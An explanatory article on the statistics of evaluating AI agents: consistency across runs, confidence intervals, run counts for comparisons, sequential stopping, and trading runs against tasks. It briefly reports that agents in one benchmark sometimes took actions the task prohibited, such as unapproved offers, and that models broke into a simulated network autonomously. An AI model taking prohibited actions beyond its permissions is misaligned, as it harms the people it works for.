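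Current models still solve many more tasks at least once than they solve every time. *CoworkerBench* (2026) simulates an organisation in which agents do everyday office work. The best agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra, solved 68.2 percent of tasks on a single run. On the 94 tasks with three scored runs, it solved 84.0 percent at least once and 50.0 percent every time (95 percent interval 40.4 to 59.6 percent). The difference is 32 tasks that it solved in some runs and failed in others. In 16 of those, the agent did something in a failing run that the task prohibited, such as making an offer nobody had approved. Someone who saw only a successful run of one of these 16 tasks would not know that the agent sometimes did this.

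Which agent looks best can depend on the statistic. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran seven models five times on each of 100 difficult programming tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 36. But GPT-6 Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 on only 9. A team that can check several attempts and keep the best may prefer Claude Opus 5.5, while a team that lets the agent act unsupervised may prefer GPT-6 Astra. With five runs per task, some of the difference between 15 and 9 could be luck.

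### Consistency as a score of its own

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They tested 15 models on two benchmarks, one of general assistant tasks and one of airline customer service. They measured outcome consistency as the average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all its runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed.

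In the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, the Princeton group reports that outcome consistency remains low and that the gap between pass@k and pass^k is substantial for every model. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The group attributes this to larger models having more ways to solve a problem, but part of the reason may be that a weak model counts as perfectly consistent on every task it always fails.

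This measure also overstates consistency when the number of runs is small. If an agent succeeds on a task exactly half the time, its true consistency is 0, but chance imbalances between successes and failures raise its expected score to 1 divided by the number of runs, which is 0.33 with three runs and 0.1 with ten. Two studies with different numbers of runs can therefore report different consistency for the same agent. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a medical benchmark, separately counts cases where all the runs agree on a wrong answer, which neither this measure nor pass^k covers.

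### Twelve successes in twelve runs

To test for a dangerous capability, AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and checked whether models could break into it without human help. In December 2026, it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both Astra models succeeded "in every completed run" and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11. If the runs were independent, the lower bounds on their success rates are 78 and 76 percent. These results are therefore strong evidence that both models usually break into this network, but either could still fail in about one of every five attempts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, even 12 straight failures would be compatible with a success rate of up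 to 22 percent.

GPT-6 Astra's result counts only completed runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth run. Leaving that run out is fair if the problem had nothing to do with the agent's actions. Counting it as a failure would make the result 11 of 12 and, because there are so few runs, lower the bound by 10 points to 66 percent.

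The bounds also apply only to the conditions of the test. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against cyber misuse. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. More runs with the same error would raise the lower bound without showing how often the model would succeed without the head start. Every run was also against the same network, so the 78 percent does not estimate the share of company networks that the model could break into.

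## How many runs are needed to tell two agents apart, and when may one stop?

Comparing two agents usually takes more runs than measuring one, because both scores are noisy and the difference between them is often small. An experimenter can calculate in advance how many runs are needed from the size of the noise and the smallest difference worth detecting.

### From noise to a number of runs

Suppose two agents each run the full benchmark n times, and each agent's score has a standard deviation of σ from run to run. Each agent's average score then has a variance of σ²/n. The variances add when we subtract one average from the other, so the difference has a standard error of σ√(2/n).

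At the 5 percent significance level, the measured difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, the measured one would fall short half the time. To clear the threshold 80 percent of the time, the true difference Δ must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. Setting Δ equal to 2.80 × σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives:

runs per agent ≈ 16 × (σ/Δ)²

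The unrounded multiplier is 15.7. Bjarnason and colleagues used this formula to calculate how many runs each agent needs on SWE-bench Verified, for the smallest, median and largest standard deviations they measured.

| True difference | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

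Stricter standards require more runs. At the median standard deviation, detecting a 2-point gain takes 9 runs at the 5 percent significance level and 14 at the 1 percent level. If the level stays at 5 percent but the power is raised to 95 percent, it takes 15.

The smallest entries are too low for most studies, because the formula treats σ as known. An experimenter who estimates σ from the same few runs has to use a t-test, which requires a larger gap to allow for the uncertain estimate. With two runs per agent and a σ of 1.5, a t-test would detect a 5-point gain only about 45 percent of the time. A third run per agent raises that above 80 percent. The correction is minor for a 2-point gain, which needs 10 runs per agent instead of 9.

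The table also applies only to benchmarks of about 500 tasks. On 50 tasks of the same kind, with a standard deviation of about 4.7 points, detecting a 2-point gain would take 87 runs per agent.

When the budget fixes the number of runs, the formula can be solved for the smallest detectable difference, which is about 4σ/√n. For three runs and a σ of 1.5 points, that is 3.4 points. Jarmak recommends choosing, before running anything, the smallest difference that would change a decision, and giving no verdict if the planned study can't detect it.

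The number of runs needed grows with the square of σ, so if the true σ is twice the estimate, the study needs four times as many runs as planned. Jarmak repeats advice from reinforcement learning to make at least 20 pilot runs, which few teams can afford with coding agents. A cheaper way to estimate σ is to compare results on individual tasks across two passes. If the passes disagree on a share d of N tasks, σ is about √(d/(2N)). With 500 tasks and disagreement on 22 percent, this gives 1.5 percentage points, with a relative error of about 4 percent, which is much more precise than an estimate from ten whole-benchmark scores. The estimate assumes that nothing, such as a slow server, shifts results on many tasks in the same direction during one pass.

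Small studies also exaggerate the differences they detect. With three runs per agent and a σ of 1.5, a measured gain must exceed 2.4 points to be significant, so a true gain of 2 points reaches significance only when chance inflates the measurement. That happens in 37 percent of such studies, and their measured gains average 3.2 points. If the true gain is 1 point, about 13 percent of studies find a significant improvement, and it averages 3 points. With nine runs per agent, the significant estimates of a true 2-point gain average 2.2 points. A significant gain from a small study therefore tends to shrink when someone repeats the comparison, even if nobody made a mistake.

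### Comparing two agents on one task

Telling two agents apart on a single task takes many more runs, because each run gives one result instead of an average over hundreds. Suppose one agent solves a task 60 percent of the time and another 80 percent. The variance of a single result is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first agent and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for the second. With their average, 0.20, as σ², the formula gives 15.7 × 0.20/0.2², or about 80 runs per agent.

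With three runs each, no result can be significant at the 5 percent level. The most lopsided outcome is three successes for one agent and none for the other. Fisher's exact test calculates how often a split this extreme would occur by chance if the agents were equally good. The three successes could then fall among the six runs in 20 equally likely ways. In two of these, one agent has all three successes, so p = 2/20 = 0.10.

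With five runs per agent, only an extreme difference is statistically significant. Five successes against two gives p = 0.17, while five against one gives p = 0.048. If the true success rates are 80 and 60 percent, five runs per agent give about a 3 percent chance of a significant result.

### Intervals for a handful of runs

Many evaluations calculate a 95 percent confidence interval for a success rate as p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed rate and n is the number of runs. This formula relies on the central limit theorem, which states that averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the method is unsafe below a few hundred results. If three runs all succeed, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the agent is certain never to fail. If four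 of five succeed, the interval extends to 115 percent.

In simulated evaluations with known success rates and 100 results each, the method's 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time, and smaller samples did worse. Bootstrap intervals, which come from drawing repeatedly from the observed results, also failed, because drawing from three successes can only produce more successes.

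The paper considers three alternatives. The Wilson interval includes every candidate rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, but calculates the standard error from the candidate rate instead of the observed one. The Clopper-Pearson interval includes every rate that would produce a result at least as extreme as the observed one, in the same direction, with a probability of 2.5 percent or more. The Bayesian interval starts from a uniform prior and contains the middle 95 percent of the posterior distribution. The results for three small samples are given below, in percent.

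| Successes | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 100 to 100 | 44 to 100 | 29 to 100 | 40 to 99 |
| 4 of 5 | 45 to 115 | 38 to 96 | 28 to 99 | 36 to 96 |
| 8 of 10 | 55 to 105 | 49 to 94 | 44 to 97 | 48 to 94 |

The Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees at least 95 percent coverage at every true rate, while the Wilson and Bayesian intervals achieve 95 percent only on average over rates. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval because Clopper-Pearson is usually wider than necessary, but its guarantee is worth the extra width when an experimenter wants to rule out a dangerous failure rate.

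They also consider Fisher's test too cautious for small samples and prefer to calculate the probability that one agent is better. With uniform priors, three successes against none give a 98.6 percent probability that the first agent is better, which seems far more conclusive than Fisher's p = 0.10. The probability is that high partly because the priors treat the agents' success rates as unrelated. If the second agent is the first with a slightly edited prompt, their rates on a task are probably close, and 98.6 percent is too high.

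### Comparing agents task by task

When both agents attempt the same tasks, an experimenter can subtract one agent's result from the other's on each task and average the differences. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this paired analysis because it removes the variation caused by some tasks being harder than others. In this invented example, two agents run five times on each of six tasks, and the table gives the percentage of runs that succeeded.

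| Task | Agent A | Agent B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 3 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 4 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 6 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Average | 63.3 | 50.0 | 13.3 |

If the experimenter treats the two columns as unrelated samples, the standard error of the 13.3-point difference is 21.4 points, because the results in each column range from near 0 to 100. The 95 percent interval is −34 to 61, so the 60 runs are inconclusive. A paired analysis of the same runs uses the differences, which range only from 0 to 20. The standard error is then 4.2 points and the interval is 2 to 24, which is evidence that agent A is better.

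The improvement from pairing depends on how strongly the agents' scores are correlated across tasks. If the scores have equal variance and a correlation of r, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 − r, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. (Miller's worked example puts the reduction at one third, but his formula gives one half.) Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models on popular question-answering benchmarks, so pairing would cut the variance by roughly 30 to 70 percent without extra runs.

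But pairing doesn't reduce the nine runs that Bjarnason and colleagues calculated. Their σ describes repeated passes over the same 500 tasks, so it doesn't include differences in task difficulty. Pairing helps when the experimenter treats the tasks as a sample and wants to draw conclusions about similar tasks.

If each agent attempts each task once, the usual paired test is McNemar's. It ignores tasks where the agents got the same result and checks whether one agent passed more of the remaining tasks than chance would explain. Suppose two equally good agents disagree on 110 of 500 tasks, which is about how often two passes of one agent would disagree if σ is 1.5 points. One of them will often lead by 10 tasks by chance. A lead has to be at least 21 tasks, or about 4 points, to be significant, and many published improvements based on single passes are smaller.

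Both kinds of paired analysis require each agent's result on every task and a record of which results belong together. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of when language models should hand work to tools, kept the results for 5,000 items but didn't link them across conditions. It therefore couldn't use McNemar's test, and it calls its claim that two conditions perform equally only suggestive. Both agents must also get the same tasks. Jarmak rejected the pairing in one of her own planned comparisons after finding that it gave one agent a modified copy of the code and the other the original.

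When many agents are compared at once, some pairs will differ significantly by chance. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these tests, re-analysed a public comparison of several models. After correcting for the number of comparisons, it found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking weren't significant.

### When two agents look the same

When a study finds no significant difference, the confidence interval shows how large a difference is still plausible. With three runs per agent and a σ of 1.5 points, the interval extends 2.4 points on either side of the measured difference. So even if the two averages are identical, either agent could be 2 points better.

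To support a claim that two agents are equal, the experimenter has to set a margin in advance, the largest difference that would still count as "the same". *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends checking that the whole 95 percent interval for the difference lies inside the margin. A common alternative, two one-sided tests, requires rejecting both "A is better by at least the margin" and "B is better by at least the margin". At the 5 percent level, this amounts to checking that a 90 percent interval lies inside the margin.

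Three runs of each agent are too few for this check to show equality within a 2-point margin, even if the averages are identical, because the 90 percent interval would extend 2.01 points either side. If the agents are equal, each needs about 17 × (σ/margin)² runs for an 80 percent chance of showing it. That is 10 runs for a 2-point margin and 39 for a 1-point margin, slightly more than it takes to detect a difference of the same size. If they differ by 1 point, each needs 28 runs for the same chance of showing that they are within 2 points of each other.

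The choice of margin can decide whether two conditions count as equivalent. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of language models as mathematics tutors, compared six conditions with 530 cases in each. Only 3 of the 15 pairs were equivalent within 5 points, but all 15 were equivalent within 10. One pair differed by only 2.1 points, but its interval extended from −2.0 to 6.2. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which measured how harnesses affect models' safety scores, set its margin at 2 points on the grounds that a smaller difference couldn't plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. Four of its 12 comparisons showed equivalence within that margin. One harness had an overall effect that was statistically significant but within the margin, which means the effect was detectable but too small to matter by that standard.

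*WitnessGym* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents construct demonstrations of bugs, used an equivalence test to check that its artificial bugs were realistic. If they were, two judges' accuracy at telling them from real bugs should be close to chance, or 50 percent. The researchers set the margin at 45 to 55 percent and state that an interval which merely includes chance isn't enough. On a secondary measure where 0.5 means chance, one judge's interval ended at 0.5525, just above the 0.55 limit, and they reported that equivalence was not established.

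A large study can provide good evidence that something makes no useful difference. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, tested whether the early part of a coding agent's run predicts whether it will succeed. They trained a small model to predict success after the first 20,000 tokens, and measured how often it scored a successful run higher than a failed run of the same task. Over 32,406 attempts the result was 50 percent, the same as guessing. The 95 percent interval was 48 to 51 percent, inside both of the study's margins for no useful difference (45 to 55 and 47 to 53 percent). A few dozen attempts could have produced the same 50 percent, but with an interval far too wide to rule out a useful signal.

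### Why a settled average proves little

The running average of an agent's results has to slow down as runs accumulate, whether or not it is close to the true value. People often stop when it levels off, which can be too early. Run n changes the average by the difference between the new result and the previous average, divided by n. A single run can therefore move a pass rate by at most 1/n, while the standard error of the pass rate shrinks only as 1/√n.

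If an agent solves a task half the time, each new result after 20 runs moves its measured pass rate by about 0.5/20, or 2.5 points. The standard error is √(0.25/20), or 11 points, so the true rate could easily be 20 points away. After 100 runs, each result moves the pass rate by about 0.5 points, and the standard error is 5 points. The standard error after n runs is about √n times the size of each move, so the more runs there are, the more a steady pass rate understates the remaining uncertainty.

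A rule such as "stop when a new run moves the average by less than 2 points" in effect sets the number of runs. For this agent, it stops the evaluation at about run 26, when the standard error is still 10 points. Unanimous results are even more misleading, because the running average never moves.

### Why repeated testing finds differences that aren't there

Another common practice is to test for a difference after every run or two and stop when the result is significant. Each test at the 5 percent level is another chance to find a difference that isn't real, and because the experimenter stops when one appears, no later runs can correct it. Miller (2010), in *How Not To Run an A/B Test*, gave the same warning to website developers who compare two versions of a page and check the results regularly.

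Simulations show how quickly repeated looks at the data raise the false-positive rate. In Bytepawn's *Early stopping in A/B testing*, two extra looks roughly doubled it, and in *Exploring A/B Testing Mistakes*, five looks raised it from 5 to about 15 percent. Likewise, if an experimenter compares two equally good agents after every fifth run, up to 25 runs each, the chance of finding a "significant" difference at some point is about 14 percent. With ten equally spaced looks the chance is 19 percent, with twenty it is 25 percent, and with no limit on the number of runs a false difference will eventually appear.

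Automation makes repeated testing easier. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an AI agent that helps people analyse experiments. Analysts' limited time used to restrict how many comparisons people made, but an agent can make another with almost no effort. The team now audits completed sessions for signs of repeated testing, including requests to extend an experiment after someone has seen its results.

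### Valid ways to stop early

An experimenter can look at the results early without raising the error rate if the looks are planned in advance and each test is made stricter. With two equally spaced looks, testing at the 2.9 percent level each time keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5 percent. The comparison that needed 9 runs per agent would then need up to 10, with the first look after 5. If the true gain is 2 points, slightly under half of such studies can stop at the first look. Those that do will report an average gain of 2.8 points, because only studies in which chance inflated the observed gain cross the threshold that early. Stopping early is therefore better suited to choosing between the agents than to measuring the difference between them.

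Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test lets evaluators decide after every run whether to stop. Suppose an agent used to succeed 90 percent of the time, and its developers want to know whether an update has reduced this to 80 percent. They start a total at zero. A failure is twice as likely at 80 percent as at 90, so each failure adds the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.69. Each success subtracts 0.12, the logarithm of 90/80. They conclude that the agent has become worse if the total reaches 2.89, and that it hasn't if the total falls to −2.25. These limits give about a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and a 10 percent chance of missing the decline.

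Five failures or twenty successes in a row would end this test. On average it takes about 54 runs whether the true rate is 80 or 90 percent, while a test with a fixed number of runs needs about 100. Bhardwaj (2026), whose system *AgentAssay* checks whether agents have become worse after a change, also estimates that sequential testing saves about half the runs. In his experiments, it saved 78 percent. He calculates that at $5 to $15 per run, 100 runs on each of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000. If the runs end before the evidence is strong enough, the system returns "inconclusive" rather than a pass or a failure.

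The drawback of Wald's test is that the experimenter must choose two specific rates and a stopping rule in advance. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) contrasts this with newer methods that remain valid whatever the reason for stopping. One is the confidence sequence, which gives a new interval after every run. An ordinary 95 percent interval has a 95 percent chance of containing the true value at one planned number of runs. With a 95 percent confidence sequence, there is at least a 95 percent chance that all the intervals contain the true value, however many runs there are. The experimenter can therefore stop at any point and report the latest interval.

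*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple formula for a pass rate after n runs:

half-width = √(ln(2/δₙ) ÷ 2n), where δₙ = 0.05 × 6/(π²n²)

The formula divides the 5 percent error allowance among all possible looks, with smaller shares for later ones. It is easy to calculate but stricter than necessary, because it counts the error risk of each look separately even though successive looks share most of their data.

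Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use tighter methods that accumulate evidence against each possible pass rate. In a simple version, the experimenter takes each candidate rate m and calculates how probable the observed results are if m is the true rate. The experimenter also averages this probability over all rates from 0 to 100 percent. When the average is at least 20 times the probability under m, the experimenter rules m out. If m is in fact the true rate, the chance that this ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. After s successes in n runs, the ratio is:

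1 ÷ [(n + 1) × C(n, s) × mˢ(1 − m)ⁿ⁻ˢ]

For an agent that has succeeded in half its runs, the table compares these intervals with an ordinary one. Each entry is the distance, in percentage points, from the observed success rate to either end of the interval.

| Runs | Ordinary interval | Evidence ratio | Simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22 | 30 | 50 |
| 100 | 10 | 16 | 26 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

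At 20 runs, the simple formula rules out almost nothing, while the evidence ratio gives a usable but wide interval of 20 to 80 percent. After three successes in three runs, the evidence ratio leaves any rate above 23 percent possible, while the Clopper-Pearson interval starts at 29 percent. An experimenter who knows the number of runs in advance should use the ordinary methods, because allowing for a stop at any time widens the interval.

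Evaluators have begun to use these methods for agents and robots. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) evaluates game-playing agents and stops as soon as a confidence sequence is narrow enough. *AnyRank* (2026) applies sequential tests to rankings of robot control programs, and notes that evaluations on physical robots often have too few runs for approximations that assume large samples. Hsu and Shekhar also tried choosing the most informative questions as the evaluation proceeded, but choosing at random sometimes worked better.

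An experimenter who wants to measure an agent's score, and not just find the better agent, can stop once the estimate is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) introduces optstop, an AISI tool that works with the evaluation framework Inspect and ends an evaluation once a Bayesian interval for the score is narrower than a chosen width. When the estimated success rate is below 1 percent, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the chosen width, because stopping too soon could miss a rare but important success.

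Pilditch tested the tool on nine evaluations of language models, each with about 200 items and ten repetitions. With a target interval width of 5 points, it would have saved between 57 and 97 percent of the trials. The shortened evaluations gave scores within 2.2 points of the full ones, and within 0.6 points on average. But the shortened and full evaluations shared data, so these figures understate how far a shortened score may lie from the true one. The tool can also stop when its interval has almost stopped narrowing, though the interval may still be wider than the target.

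The nine evaluations used questions and writing tasks, which are much cheaper to repeat than coding-agent runs. If an agent solves a task about half the time, estimating its success rate to within 10 points takes about 96 runs even with an ordinary interval, and to within 5 points takes 384. If the average score on a 500-task benchmark has a σ of 1.5 points, nine passes are enough to estimate it to within 1 point.

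## With a fixed budget, is it better to buy more runs or more tasks?

More tasks are usually better for measuring how well an agent does a kind of work, because a second run of the same task repeats whatever makes that task unusually easy or hard. More runs can be better when new tasks are expensive to write, or when the goal is to compare two similar agents.

### Two sources of variance

Suppose an agent attempts n tasks K times each. Its average score can mislead because the n tasks happen to be easier or harder than such tasks usually are, or because the agent was lucky or unlucky in its runs. Between-task variance, σb², measures how much the agent's true success rate differs from task to task. Within-task variance, σw², is the run-to-run part, the mean of p(1 − p) from the earlier formula. If the tasks are independent draws from a larger pool, then:

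variance of the average score = σb²/n + σw²/(nK)

Adding tasks shrinks both terms, while adding runs of the same tasks shrinks only the second. For pass-or-fail results, σb² and σw² add up to m(1 − m), where m is the average success rate, so an agent that averages 50 percent has a total variance of 0.25. The table assumes that 0.15 of this is between tasks and 0.10 is within them, and gives the standard error, in percentage points, for four ways to allocate 500 runs.

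| Design | Standard error for tasks of this kind | Standard error for these tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tasks, 1 run each | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 250 tasks, 2 runs each | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 100 tasks, 5 runs each | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| 50 tasks, 10 runs each | 5.7 | 1.4 |

With 100 tasks, the standard error can't fall below √(0.15/100), or 3.9 points, however many runs each task gets. A single run on each of 167 tasks gives the same standard error.

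### These tasks, or tasks like them

The last column of the table leaves out the first term of the formula, which is correct if the claim is only about the tasks the agent attempted. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions are public, where the candidate needs to know only those questions. A company that wants an agent only for its 40 recurring maintenance jobs is in the same position.

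Most benchmark scores support a broader claim, such as "this agent fixes about half of real bugs". Anthropic describes benchmark questions as a sample from an unseen "question universe", whose average is the quantity of interest. For a claim like that, leaving out the first term makes the result look more precise than it is.

*RecurSciBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve themselves at data-driven research, calculates its standard errors from repeated runs alone. One agent scored 0.5053 ± 0.0058 before a round of self-improvement and 0.5090 ± 0.0035 after it. Those margins apply only to further runs on the same tasks, and the scores could change much more on a new set of research problems.

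*AGIBenchmark* (2026) has 24 tasks with one run each in its main conditions, and warns that its results don't estimate run-to-run variability. But the spread of single results across tasks includes both run-to-run variance and differences between tasks, so it gives the right standard error for a broader claim about similar tasks. For an agent that solves half of the 24 tasks, this is √(0.25/24), or about 10 percentage points.

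If someone runs 100 tasks from a benchmark of 500 to predict the score on all 500, the first term is multiplied by the share of tasks left out, here four fifths, and the standard error is 3.7 points instead of 4.1. If they run all 500, the first term disappears.

New tasks also have to be different enough from the old ones. Ten bugs from one project may share a build system and obscure conventions, so they carry less information than ten bugs from ten projects. Anthropic found that accounting for clusters of related questions can more than triple the standard error on popular question-answering benchmarks.

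### When a new task costs more than a run

If the tasks already exist, adding one uses little more of the budget than the run itself, so it is best to run every task once before repeating any. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the same formula in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*. In their example, the between-task variance is five times the within-task variance. With 400 runs, 100 tasks run 4 times each give a standard error 68 percent lower than 10 tasks run 40 times each.

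Writing a new task can cost far more than running it. Somebody has to find a suitable problem, prepare an environment and write tests that accept every correct solution. If a new task costs C and a run costs c, each task with K runs costs C + Kc, and a budget B pays for B/(C + Kc) tasks. Putting that number into the variance formula gives:

variance = (σb² + σw²/K) × (C + Kc) ÷ B

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on K. One, σb²cK, grows with the number of runs, and the other, σw²C/K, shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so:

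best number of runs per task = √((σw²/σb²) × (C/c))

If a task costs $300 and a run costs $3, the variances above give an optimum of √(0.667 × 100), or about 8 runs per task. A budget of $32,400 then covers 100 tasks with 8 runs each, for a standard error of 4.0 points. With one run per task, it would cover about 107 tasks, and the standard error would be 4.8 points.

The exact number of runs per task matters little, since any number from 3 to 20 keeps the standard error within 4 percent of its minimum. Going from one run to two lowers the standard error for the same budget once a new task uses more of the budget than 2σb²/σw² runs, which is three runs in this example.

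### How large the two variances are

Wang, a researcher at Meta, measured the variance between tasks and within them for many language models and benchmarks. A companion website, *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* (2026), gives figures for 150 models on SWE-bench Verified. The typical standard error of a single pass is 2.2 percentage points, of which the between-task part is 1.8. Squaring these as fractions and multiplying by the 500 tasks gives a total variance of about 0.24, with 0.16 between tasks and 0.08 within them. The split is less certain than the total because most leaderboard entries have only one attempt per task, but repeated passes by other agents imply a similar within-task variance of 0.06 to 0.11. For SWE-bench Pro, the variance is about 0.12 between tasks and 0.06 within them. The website doesn't correct either benchmark for clusters of related tasks, so the true standard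 errors may be larger.

Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes an index that averages three benchmarks with 322 tasks in total. Agents attempt each task three times. If the variances resemble those of SWE-bench Verified, making three attempts per task instead of one lowers the standard error of an agent's score from 2.9 to 2.5 points for tasks of this kind in general, and from 1.7 to 1.0 points for these 322 tasks alone. The extra attempts are therefore mostly useful for comparing agents on the same tasks.

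In such a comparison, the between-task term depends on how much the difference between the agents varies from task to task. This variation can be very small, because similar models tend to find the same tasks hard. For SWE-bench Verified, the website gives a standard error of 1.9 points for a paired difference, with a between-task part of only 0.22 points. With those figures, 500 runs per agent give a standard error of 1.9 points if each run is on a different task, and just under 2.0 points if 100 tasks are run five times each. When the agents are similar, more runs of the same tasks are almost as good as more tasks.

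Wang's rule of thumb for comparisons with one run per task is that the standard error of the difference between two models is about the same as the standard error of one model's score, √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the model's average success rate and N is the number of tasks. For 500 tasks and a score near 50 percent, that is 2.2 points, so a lead has to reach about 4.4 points to be significant. A reader can apply this to published scores without per-task results. If the two models' results were not paired by task, the standard error would be larger by a factor of √2.

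The rule follows from a simple model of task difficulty. Suppose two models have the same chance u of solving any given task, and u is near 0 or 1 for most tasks. Wang models u with a U-shaped distribution, Beta(p, 1 − p), which fits the data well. Any difference between the two models' results is then due to chance, and the variance of that difference on one task is twice the average of u(1 − u). Under this distribution, it equals p(1 − p), the variance of a single model's result.

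Averaging over repeated attempts can make small differences detectable. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model, testing both on SWE-bench Verified as training went on. With one attempt per task, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors, short of the 1.96 needed for significance. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints (saved versions of the model) raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

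This advantage depends on the agents being similar. Wang's plots include only pairs with fairly close scores. Suppose one agent has a 10 percent chance of solving each task, while another always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. The difference between them varies widely from task to task, and only more tasks can show how they would compare on tasks outside the evaluation. Agents with very different harnesses may be closer to this case than two versions of one model are.

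### The intraclass correlation

Mustahsan and colleagues summarise the two variances in one number, the intraclass correlation coefficient:

ICC = σb² ÷ (σb² + σw²)

The correlation between two runs of the same task is 0.6 in the worked example. This is the ρ in the earlier correction for treating repeated runs as independent. Researchers measured it on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants that often require tools, and on 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests whether a system can find and combine facts from several documents. Most of the models answered each question 64 times. The correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and from 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES.

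One agent can have a higher coefficient than another and still vary more from run to run. On GAIA's hardest level, GPT-4o had a coefficient of 0.30 and GPT-5 had 0.63, and Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 was much more consistent. But the published figures imply a within-task variance of about 0.09 for GPT-5 and about 0.04 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o answered only 6.6 percent of the questions correctly, so its results varied little, either between runs or between questions. GPT-5's coefficient was higher only because its success rate differed so much between questions. The coefficient is enough to choose the number of runs per task, which depends on the ratio of the two variances, but the standard error depends on the size of each.

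The paper recommends 8 to 16 runs per task for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning, because the coefficient kept falling up to those numbers of runs. For GPT-4o on GAIA's easiest level, it fell from 0.65 with two runs to 0.56 with 64. Most of that fall comes from the formula, which estimates between-task variance from the spread of the tasks' average scores. With K runs per task, chance variation in those averages adds σw²/K to the estimate. Based on the 64-run figures, this error alone would raise the coefficient to 0.64 with two runs.

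Wang's method subtracts the excess. With that correction, two runs on each of many tasks give an estimate that is right on average, so these results are only a weak reason to run every task 32 times. The 32-run recommendation is also for measuring consistency, and the same paper advises adding tasks first when measuring the average score.

### What a coding-agent run costs

Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra, at its highest effort setting, cost $7.09 per task on the coding index. That was about 40 percent less than Claude Fable 5.1, which therefore cost roughly $12. Both figures are the token cost of an average attempt. At $7.09 a run, one pass over a 500-task benchmark costs about $3,500. Detecting a 2-point gain takes nine passes per agent, which would cost about $64,000 for two agents.

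The cost per task varies widely between agents. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports costs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which uses 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The median was $3.26 per task, and costs ranged from $0.08 with DeepSeek R1 to $32 with Claude Opus 4.1 at high effort. The leaderboard's first round of evaluations cost about $40,000 with only one pass per configuration.

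The price of a given level of AI performance is falling by a factor of 13 a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research by Epoch AI. In January 2025, one model could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another did so for 0.04 cents. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, so the rate may not apply to coding agents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower fall, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, on benchmarks that included software engineering.

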